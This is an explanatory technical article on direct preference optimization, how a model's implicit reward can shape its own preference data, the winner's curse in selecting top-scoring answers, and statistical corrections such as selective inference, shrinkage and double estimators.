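# Selection bias when a language model's own reward estimates shape its preference data

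## How a model trained on preferences comes to score its own answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect human judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. DPO doesn't use a second model, but a language model trained with DPO still has a score for every answer it could give, and anyone with access to its probabilities can compute that score.

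Researchers have started to use this score to build the next batch of training data. Options chosen for their high estimates tend to be worse than estimated (the winner's curse), so training on data selected this way might reinforce any errors in the score.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of them labeled as better. For example, the documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source tool for training on such pairs, gives the prompt "The sky is" with "blue" as the chosen answer and "green" as the rejected one. The label is an outside label if it comes from a person, a separate reward model or another language model, and a self-label if the model being trained assigns it using its own scores.

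To turn labels into numbers, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change these chances.

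A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the network to maximize the probability of the observed labels. For a pair with winner w and loser l, this means minimizing −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

The language model then becomes a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over the answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that achieves

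the highest value of: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, a fixed earlier version of the model, usually the one developers trained on example answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own answers, and it equals zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and because without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A policy that is trained too long to increase an imperfect reward can end up worse by the true standard, which is called overoptimization.

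### From reward to policy and back

For any given reward, the penalized problem has an exact solution. The objective for one prompt is the average, over the policy's answers, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective gives −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. So the best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward.

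This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Both answers in a pair share a prompt and so share Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and the awkward term cancels. Put this expression into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy π in place of π*, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

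−log σ( β log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)] )

This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with β log(π/π₀), the implicit reward, in place of the network's output. Minimizing the loss simultaneously fits the implicit reward to the labels and produces the policy that is optimal for that reward.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *PILAF*, a paper on how to sample answers for labeling, that any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Given the reference policy, the policy and its implicit reward determine each other, so when the reward overrates an answer, the model also gives that answer too often.

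Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. Because of that constant, it makes no sense to compare the implicit rewards of answers to different prompts. The meaningful quantity is the reward margin, the difference between the implicit rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

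### A worked example

This example uses two answers to one prompt and β = 0.1, the value Feng and colleagues use throughout their experiments. The log-probabilities are made up, and each is a sum over the tokens (word pieces) of an answer.

| | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference policy | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −42 | −50 | 8 | 0.8 |
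| Answer B | −61 | −58 | −3 | −0.3 |

The reward margin is 0.8 − (−0.3) = 1.1. σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75, so the model's implied chance that a judge prefers A is about 75%.

A margin can grow while both answers become less likely, so a wider margin does not show that the model has become more likely to give the better answer. Suppose more training takes the policy's log-probabilities to −52 for A and −75 for B. The implicit rewards fall to −0.2 and −1.7, but the margin rises to 1.5. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats this as one of DPO's core weaknesses, since the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the training data.

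The margin also affects how much each pair changes the model. The gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by σ(r̂(x, l) − r̂(x, w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. With the numbers in the table, the weight is σ(−1.1), or 0.25, if the label marks A as the winner, and 0.75 if it marks B. Other things equal, a label that contradicts the score in this example moves the model three times as much as one that agrees with it.

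Ordinary DPO training makes no further use of these numbers. The code in Lambert's book computes implicit rewards only for logging. Hugging Face's tool reports two training metrics, the average margin and the share of pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly.

### Repeating the training in rounds

In its original form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, and many developers still use it that way. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a DPO stage on pairs with a clear gap in quality. According to Lambert, a large model wrote the chosen answers and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answers, so the scores of the model being trained did not affect the data. *Thomson* (2026), another technical report, places two DPO stages before reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning performs slightly better, but that methods like DPO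 are still widely used because they are simple.

Iterative DPO replaces the fixed set of pairs with new ones in each round. For each prompt, the developers sample several answers from the latest policy, obtain a label for a pair of them, and run DPO on the new pairs. The method is usually called online DPO when rounds are very short. Feng and colleagues, for instance, collect new pairs after a full pass through the prompts in their iterative experiments and after every training step in their online ones.

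*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on a family of small models, describes the online version as used in released models. For each prompt, the developers drew two answers from the current policy and had a separate reward model estimate the probability that each was the better one. They weighted the loss by those probabilities instead of labeling one answer the winner, and automatically counted an answer stuck in an endless loop as the loser. They found that online training matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on fixed data.

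Implementations differ in whether they update the reference policy between rounds. Feng and colleagues keep one reference throughout, while Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, replace it each round with the policy from the previous round. Because a margin is always relative to a reference, margins from rounds with different references can't be compared directly. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of DPO in successive stages, deals with this by letting the reference change during training but measuring all margins against the original base model.

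### Where the score enters the data

The implicit reward always has some effect on which answers are generated for labeling, because the policy's samples lean toward answers with a high implicit reward. Feng and colleagues deliberately strengthen this effect. Half of the time, their method draws both answers from the current policy. The other half, it draws one answer from a version of the policy tilted toward high implicit reward and one from a version tilted away from it. The upward tilt multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r̂), which in the worked example would triple the odds of A against B. An outside judge then labels the pair. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a bonus to the DPO loss that encourages the policy to explore answers outside its existing data.

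A developer can also leave generation unchanged and use the score to choose which pairs the judge labels. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) do this in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They sample a large batch of prompts, generate two answers to each, rank the pairs by the absolute size of the reward margin, and send the top of the ranking to GPT-4 for labeling. Then they retrain the model from its original weights on all the labels so far. They choose large margins because of the gradient weight. The model is confident about these pairs, so the correction is large if the judge disagrees. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) test a version of this rule on newer models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, first choosing the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain and then choosing pairs by margin. Feng and colleagues include a related rule among their baselines,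 which generates eight answers and submits the ones with the highest and lowest implicit reward to the judge.

Filtering pairs that already have labels is a variant of this. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, subtract the implicit reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one, and keep roughly the tenth of the data where this gap is smallest. Because the labels are known, the smallest gaps are the negative ones, where the score contradicts the label. The filter can therefore favor pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, as can the rule that Muldrew and colleagues follow, even though they prefer large gaps. The filter is less circular, however, because Qi and colleagues typically score the pairs with a different model from the one they then train.

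The feedback loop is tightest when the model's own score determines the preference labels. Chen and colleagues sample several answers per prompt from the latest policy, label the one with the highest implicit reward the winner and the one with the lowest the loser, and run DPO on the result. No outside judge takes part after the initial DPO training. The iterative algorithm in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) accepts either a separate reward model or the implicit reward as its scoring function, so switching between them requires only a tiny code change. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), a separate preference model classifies pairs of model-generated answers more accurately than the implicit reward does. Chen and colleagues also call the implicit reward an imperfect proxy for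 human preferences. They subtract a length penalty from it because the raw score favors long answers, and they mix some of the original labeled pairs into every round.

### Correction or reinforcement

Suppose that B is really the better answer in the worked example, so the margin of 1.1 in favor of A is a mistake. An outside judge would probably choose B, and the update would then push against the mistake with a weight of 0.75. Selecting pairs by their margin might even speed up the correction, since it sends the judge the pairs on which a mistake would be largest. But the judge can't correct the mistake if the policy comes to give answers like B such low probability that it stops producing them, because the judge will then never see them.

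Outside labels also contain errors. When Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each label the same 50 pairs twice, GPT-4 gave the same label both times for more than 90% of the pairs, and GPT-3.5 for only about 60%.

When the model labels the pair itself, A wins because the model already scores it higher. The update then widens a margin that was already wrong, and no label in that round can contradict the score. Self-labeling may still improve the model if the score orders most pairs correctly. Training on those labels may teach the policy to apply sound judgments to prompts where it had not yet done so, and the gain could outweigh the damage from mislabeled pairs.

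In both kinds of loop, the open question is whether the data a score selects tend to correct the score's errors or strengthen them, and how much that depends on where the label comes from.

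## Why the highest-scoring of several answers is overrated

Suppose a model scores several answers to a prompt with some error but no bias, so its errors on any given answer average out to zero. The highest score will still tend to be too high, because an answer is more likely to score highest when the error raises its score.

Harrison and March described this effect in 1984 in work on the surprises that follow decisions, and Smith and Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

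pick's estimate − pick's true value ≥ pick's estimate − best's true value ≥ best's estimate − best's true value

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the pick. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the overstatement, on the left, averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be independent or follow a particular distribution.

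The older term, winner's curse, comes from auctions, where many bidders estimate the value of one item and whoever overestimates it most tends to win. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats both curses as the result of taking the highest of several noisy judgments. Bidders all judge the same item, but answers to a prompt differ in quality. These real differences help decide which answer scores highest, which makes the curse milder.

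In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options have the same true value, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. The bias is largest when the true values are equal, but a scoring method that usually picks the best option can still overstate its value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three options with evenly spaced values, because a simulation error had made the original ones too low. When neighboring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, but it is still too high by 0.54 on average. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and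 0.21.

An error shared by all the answers cancels from the reward margin, just as Z(x) does, so only errors that differ between answers can affect the ranking.

### Regression to the mean

The size of the overstatement depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from error. Write each score as the true reward plus an error. Suppose that the true rewards of the answers to a prompt are normally distributed around an average m with standard deviation s, and that the errors are independent of them and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation e. The scores then have variance s² + e². The share of this variance that comes from true reward is the reliability of the score:

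λ = s² / (s² + e²)

For normal distributions, the expected true reward of an answer with a given score is

m + λ · (score − m)

On average, then, a fraction λ of an answer's lead over the others is real and the rest is luck. Answers with extreme scores have true rewards closer to the average, which is known as regression to the mean. Among K answers, the highest score lies √(s² + e²) · κ above m on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying this lead by the error's share of the variance gives

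overstatement = (1 − λ) · √(s² + e²) · κ

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same formula for language models that rewrite their own instructions, and also measure the overstatement in that setting. They give κ as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, so the overstatement grows much more slowly than the number of candidates.

### An example with sixteen answers

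If the true rewards and the errors for 16 answers to one prompt both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and their reliability is one half. The highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.41 × 1.77 ≈ 2.5. On average, half of that difference comes from higher true reward and half from error.

| | Score relative to average | True reward relative to average |
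|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring answer | +2.5 | +1.25 |
| Bottom-scoring answer | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| Gap between them | 5.0 | 2.5 |

A developer who pairs the top answer with the bottom one sees a margin twice as large as the true difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an estimated margin of 5.0 implies that a judge would prefer the top answer 99% of the time, while a true difference of 2.5 implies 92%. Random pairs are inflated by the same factor, since the higher-scoring answer leads by an estimated 1.6 on average but its true lead averages 0.8. Taking the extremes of 16 answers keeps the proportion the same but increases the absolute error in the margin.

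However, the score orders the top and bottom answers much more reliably than it orders a random pair. Given the scores, the true difference between the top and bottom answers has an expected value of about 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so it rarely falls below zero. Allowing for variation in the gap from prompt to prompt, the score orders them wrongly only about 1% of the time. For a random pair, the score difference has a correlation of 0.71 with the true difference, and the score gets the order wrong 25% of the time.

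Selection therefore inflates margins while making labels more accurate. A self-label records only which answer scored higher, so the inflation does not affect it. If errors behaved like this, a model could safely label the extremes itself. Sending them to an outside judge, as Muldrew and colleagues do with the pairs with the largest margins, would reveal few mistakes.

### Several definitions of the curse's size

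Researchers use "winner's curse" for different quantities. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three measures of the damage from selection, and each has a different value in the 16-answer example. The truly best of the 16 answers has a reward 1.77 above average, but it often doesn't have the highest score.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective winner's curse | Score of the top-scoring answer minus its own true reward | 2.50 − 1.25 = 1.25 |
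| Global winner's curse | Score of the top-scoring answer minus the true reward of the best answer | 2.50 − 1.77 = 0.73 |
| Regret | True reward of the best answer minus that of the top-scoring answer | 1.77 − 1.25 = 0.52 |

The selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret. Overstatement means the selective curse, which misleads a developer who judges a model's progress by its own scores. Regret is what the developer loses by picking the wrong answer. In this example, halving every score's distance from the average would remove the overstatement, but the regret would stay at 0.52 because the ranking would not change.

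In a comparison between versions of a model, the starting version's score may be inflated too. Hu and Tang define inflation as a version's score on the data used for selection minus its accuracy on held-out data. The reported gain is overstated by the final version's inflation minus the starting version's. If both scores are inflated by the same amount, the reported gain is accurate.

### Errors that break the pattern

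The 1% figure assumes that the scoring errors include no extreme outliers. Suppose a score is exact for 14 of the 16 answers, but 10 points too high for one of the others and 10 points too low for the other. Those two answers will almost always rank first and last, and since either is equally likely to be the better one, the score orders the selected pair wrongly 50% of the time, against about 12% for a random pair. Labeling this pair with the model's own score would be useless, but an outside judge would find many mistakes by checking the pairs with the largest score margins.

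Errors of this kind are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the effect of keeping only answers that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the remaining answers grows without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true rewards, that average ends up no better than the average of all answers, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. A KL penalty like the one behind DPO does not rule this out, because with heavy-tailed errors some policies that barely differ from the reference policy get an arbitrarily high proxy reward without any improvement in true reward.

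*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options. If the errors are normal, this correlation shrinks toward zero very slowly as selection narrows. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true values, it becomes negative, so further selection does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with thick-tailed errors, a score with a 0.99 correlation to the true value can become counterproductive for choosing anything narrower than the top 14%. Choosing the best of 16 answers selects the top 6%, which by the same rule requires a correlation of about 0.998. The score in the 16-answer example has a correlation of only 0.71, and it works there because the errors are normal.

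Some evidence suggests that real reward models have light-tailed errors, which is the safe case. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and others written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and a deliberate search for high-scoring texts found no enormous rewards. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but both models were separate reward models, and an implicit reward could behave differently.

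Light-tailed errors aren't enough if the size of the errors varies between answers. Arbuzov points out that when groups are ranked by their averages, small groups tend to fill both ends because their averages are noisier. The implicit reward is probably noisiest for unusual answers, since the training pairs contain few examples like them. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would then favor unusual ones, whose ranking is least reliable.

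In an extreme example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average and has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but a very high score is still much more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre answer than from a truly exceptional answer. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the answers above it falls back to zero, the same as picking at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case where large errors accompany low true values. True value then falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, so the thickness of the tails alone doesn't determine how well selecting for high scores works.

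### When the error has a recognizable cause

Errors tied to a feature of the text cause a different problem, because a model can learn the feature. Suppose that the entire error in the 16-answer example is a bonus for length, and that length has nothing to do with quality. The top answer still leads the bottom one by 5.0 points, 2.5 from quality and 2.5 from length, and the label is still right about 99% of the time. But length predicts the winner just as well as quality does, so a model trained on many such pairs may learn to write longer answers. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset because their direction varies from prompt to prompt, whereas the length bonus always favors longer answers.

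Having an outside judge who ignores length label the pairs would only partly solve the length bias. The judge would nearly always pick the same winner as the score, so the winning answers would still be longer on average, and only the rare disagreements would help the model separate length from quality. On random pairs, the same judge would pick the shorter answer as often as the longer one. A biased score can therefore bias the data through the choice of pairs, even if every label is correct. Chen and colleagues use a length penalty to counter this kind of bias in the implicit reward.

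Averaging the scores of several models removes only the errors that the models do not share. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Models trained on similar preference data could easily share a bias toward longer answers.

### Accurate models with illusory gains

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the curse can persist despite two common precautions. One is to check that a score makes accurate predictions on fresh data. The other is to split the data, fitting one model to choose an option and a second to evaluate the choice, so that the same chance errors do not affect both.

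In one constructed example, an analyst chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak just before the full dose, then drops to zero at the full dose. The analyst has unlimited, noise-free data from randomly chosen doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The model is misspecified, meaning that no such line can match the truth, but it comes very close for almost every dose. With a peak of height 1 at a dose of 0.99, the mean squared error is only about 0.003. However, the line keeps rising, so the analyst chooses the full dose and expects an outcome of 0.995, when the actual outcome is zero.

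Splitting the data makes no difference, because with unlimited data each part produces the same line. The error comes from a small region where the model is badly wrong, rather than from chance as in Smith and Winkler's examples, and choosing the highest prediction selects a point in that region.

Bastani and colleagues also show that a model capable of representing the truth can fail in a similar way. Their second example matches people to two locations, with nearly all past data coming from one of them. Outcomes depend on a personal characteristic, not on location. The data barely distinguish the effect of the characteristic from its combined effect with location, so regularization, which keeps the model's estimates small and stable, divides the effect between the two. The model then predicts a benefit from matching people to locations, although none exists. In a larger simulation based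 on the placement of refugees in 43 locations, standard methods estimated employment gains of around 60%, although the simulation was designed so that no placement policy could raise expected employment.

Similar conditions may hold for a model trained with DPO, since the KL penalty is a form of regularization and any set of preference pairs covers only a small part of the answers the model could give. An implicit reward might order nearly all held-out pairs correctly and still badly overrate the answers that the policy moves toward. In the dosing example, a single observation at the full dose would reveal the mistake. Labeling a top-scoring answer can provide such an observation only if the label comes from outside the model.

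## Statistical corrections for estimates made after selection

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. That guarantee assumes the analyst decided what to estimate before looking at the data. If the analyst uses the same data to choose the target, as when a developer estimates the quality of the top-scoring answer, the interval misses the true value more often. Methods that restore the guarantee are called post-selection inference, or selective inference.

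Suppose again that the scores of 16 answers have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary 95% interval for an answer extends 1.96 above and below its score. If all the answers are equally good, the interval around the highest score contains the true reward only 67% of the time, because this requires all 16 errors to be below 1.96. In the earlier example, where true rewards vary as much as the errors do, it does so about 81% of the time.

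### Intervals that hold for every choice

One solution is to make all the intervals wide enough to be correct at the same time. It then doesn't matter which one the analyst picks, or how. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, developed this approach for regression, where analysts often try many sets of variables before settling on one. For 16 independent scores, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.95, which makes every interval 50% wider. For 1,000 scores, it rises to 4.05.

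This correction widens the intervals even when the winner is obvious. The intervals also remain centered on an inflated score, so they have to be long enough to make up for the bias. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared symmetric intervals of this kind with alternatives that adjust for the selection directly. They found that the alternatives were shorter, in some settings shorter than even the best possible symmetric interval. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, reduce the widening by concentrating on the winner and its closest rivals.

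Simultaneous intervals are correct on average across the possible winners, but they can be unreliable for a particular winner. In their review of the field, *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulate one candidate with a true value of 4 and others with a true value of 0. Simultaneous 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won, which is when a developer doing preference training most needs a warning.

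### Conditioning on the winner

Fithian, Sun and Taylor developed a general theory of the main alternative, which considers only the repetitions in which the same option wins. For independent normal scores, the calculation also holds the runner-up's score fixed. Call the winner's score x and the runner-up's score l. Since the winner must have scored above l, its score follows a normal distribution with everything below l cut off. The 95% interval contains every true value μ for which

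0.025 ≤ P(X ≥ x, given that X ≥ l) ≤ 0.975

where X is normally distributed around μ with a standard deviation of 1. The value of μ that makes this probability exactly 0.5 serves as a corrected estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. An estimate that is right on average is out of reach, because, as *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) explains, no such estimator exists once the same sample has selected one treatment over another.

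Solving the formula for several leads gives the following results, with estimates and limits measured from the winner's score.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Corrected estimate | 95% interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −6.8 | −36.9 to +1.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 | −7.5 to +1.8 | 9.3 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −3.9 to +1.9 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −2.4 to +2.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −2.0 to +2.0 | 4.0 |

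With a lead of three standard errors, the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one, which is 3.9 standard errors long. With a lead of only 0.1 standard errors, the interval is too wide to be useful, because the data can't rule out that the winning answer is very poor. A normal distribution with a very low mean, once cut off at l, is concentrated just above l, so a very poor answer that won would also tend to win narrowly.

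In the 16-answer example, the average lead is about 0.7, which gives a conditional interval of length 7.3, compared with 5.9 for the simultaneous interval. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the expected length of the conditional interval is infinite.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) describes the conditional method more simply. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true value were zero. We can conclude at the 10% level that the winner's true value is above zero only if its p-value is at most a tenth of the runner-up's. Strong evidence for the runner-up therefore makes it harder to conclude that the winner's true value is above zero.

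### The hybrid method

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, combine the two approaches. They first compute a 99.5% simultaneous interval, then apply the conditional method assuming the true value lies inside it, with a small adjustment for the chance that it doesn't. The resulting interval is never longer than the 99.5% simultaneous interval, which is 7.2 long for 16 answers, but the guarantee again holds only on average over possible winners.

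Their main example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other sites showed little effect. A later replication at 12 new sites found an average loss of $1,135. In simulations based on the trial, ordinary 95% intervals for the best site contained the true effect less than 82% of the time, so the winner's curse was a plausible explanation for the gap. But San Jose had won by such a wide margin that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues therefore conclude that the two sets of sites differed.

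The corrections matter more in the second example, which selects neighborhoods by the estimated later income of children who grow up there. Ordinary estimates put the average advantage of the selected neighborhoods at 12.25 percentile points, with an average interval length of 1.13. Hybrid estimates put it at 10.27, with an average length of 3.58, and conditional estimates put it at 8.19, with an average length of 21.46.

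Sood finds that the hybrid method is always at least as good as a cruder alternative, which splits the allowed error between the simultaneous and conditional methods and uses the better result. However, the improvement is small.

### Separate data for picking and estimating

Data splitting works even when nobody can describe how the choice was made, and standard formulas apply to the data held back for estimation. However, choosing with less data tends to make the choice worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, picking a site with only half the data lowered the true effect at the chosen site by $514 on average, or over 26%.

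A developer with only one score per answer can create two by adding noise, a technique called data thinning. For each answer, the developer draws a random number z from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the scoring error. The developer then uses the score plus z to pick an answer, and the score minus z to estimate its reward. The errors in the two new scores are independent if the original error is normal and its standard deviation is known. In the 16-answer example, the extra noise lowers the average true reward of the chosen answer from 1.25 to 1.02. If the original error's standard deviation were 2 and the developer believed it was 1, the two new errors would have a correlation of 0.6, and much of the bias would return.

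Recent work on randomized conditional methods tries to waste less information by adding some noise to the choice, then using all the data for the estimate and correcting for the selection. In simulations with regression trees, Neufeld and colleagues find that these methods give shorter intervals than splitting or thinning for the same quality of selection. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) finds that randomized estimators also have the lowest error when an analyst reports only promising results and the true effect is near zero.

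In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose each option with a probability proportional to an exponential of its score. A formula sets the temperature, which controls the randomness, so that the average loss in score stays below a chosen limit. In their first simulation, the method selected nearly as well as always taking the top scores, and older conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new method's. Feng and colleagues' tilted sampling works similarly, but over all possible texts instead of a short list.

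### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each estimate toward the average, as the factor λ does in the regression-to-the-mean formula. It uses Bayesian reasoning, updating a prior (an assumed distribution of true rewards) with the scores. Because the scores already determine which answer wins, knowing the winner adds no information, and the estimates need no further correction for selection.

The accuracy of the result depends on the prior. A common approach, empirical Bayes, estimates the prior from the data, usually as a normal distribution. Andrews and colleagues tested it in simulations of the neighborhood data, where the true distribution wasn't normal. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it, and the coverage of the resulting 95% intervals ranged from 1% to just over 80% across metropolitan areas.

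Shrinkage can also improve the choice of answer if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose an unusual answer scores 3 with a reliability of 0.2 and an ordinary one scores 1.5 with a reliability of 0.8, both measured from an average of zero. Multiplying each score by its reliability gives shrunken estimates of 0.6 and 1.2, so the ordinary answer becomes the better choice. To apply this, a developer would need to know how reliable the implicit reward is for each kind of answer.

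### Double estimators

Selection bias can compound in reinforcement learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It uses the highest current estimate for that next value, so overestimates spread to the values of earlier actions and raise the estimates made in later updates.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) uses roulette to demonstrate the problem. Q-learning could choose any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, its estimated value for every bet was more than $22 under one learning schedule and more than $9 under another.

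His solution keeps two sets of estimates, each learned from separate experience. It uses one set to choose the next action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. Because the second set's errors are independent of the choice, its estimate of the chosen action is right on average. The chosen action isn't always the best one, so the method tends to underestimate the best available value. In the 16-answer example, it would remove the overstatement but leave the regret. In repeated learning, this underestimation can make the algorithm settle on values that aren't optimal, and *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) proposes a lower limit on the estimates to prevent this.

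Double DQN, the standard neural version of Double Q-learning, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second estimator. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead train two sets of estimates that evaluate each other's choices. This reduced overestimation and gave better overall results on 57 Atari games. They note that even separately trained estimators can have related errors if they learn from the same experience.

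The roulette result doesn't apply directly to iterative DPO, because Q-learning uses the inflated estimate itself as a training target, and the model's own preference labels don't include that estimate.

### What preference training would need

Most of these methods correct a value. The correction wouldn't change a self-label, but it could help a developer who judges progress by the score, weights pairs by their estimated margins, or discards pairs below a threshold.

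Testing which answer is better can be easier than estimating how good it is. Sood discusses a known result for independent normal scores with equal error variances, where an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is enough to show that the winner is truly the best, with no further correction. In the 16-answer example, this takes a lead of 2.8, while the average lead is 0.7. Comparing the top answer with the bottom one requires a correction for all 120 possible pairs, which raises the necessary gap to about 5.0. The average gap between top and bottom is also about 5.0, so around half of these pairs would pass. Keeping only those would discard many correct labels, since the score orders about 99% of top-bottom pairs correctly.

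Conditional methods require a known selection rule. Taking the highest of 16 scores is easy to specify, but the same weights that produce the scores also generated the 16 answers. After several rounds, the selection depends on the whole history of training. Neufeld and colleagues point out that even for much simpler procedures, statisticians must derive the conditional distribution again for each new selection rule.

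The methods also assume a known error distribution, usually a normal one with mean zero and known variance. An implicit reward has no measurement noise of this kind, because scoring the same answer twice with the same weights gives the same number. Its errors come from the limited set of labels, the training process and the model's limits. A developer could estimate some of this variation by retraining on different samples of the labels, but that wouldn't reveal errors that all the retrained models share, like the one in the dosing example.

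An outside judge, unlike a self-label, can provide the separate data that splitting requires. The judge's label, collected after the score has chosen a pair, is a new measurement, much like the second estimate in double Q-learning. In the 16-answer example, the judge would agree with the score on about 92% of top-and-bottom pairs, not the 99% that the margins imply. Labels for 400 such pairs would measure the agreement rate to within about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal that the margins are inflated.

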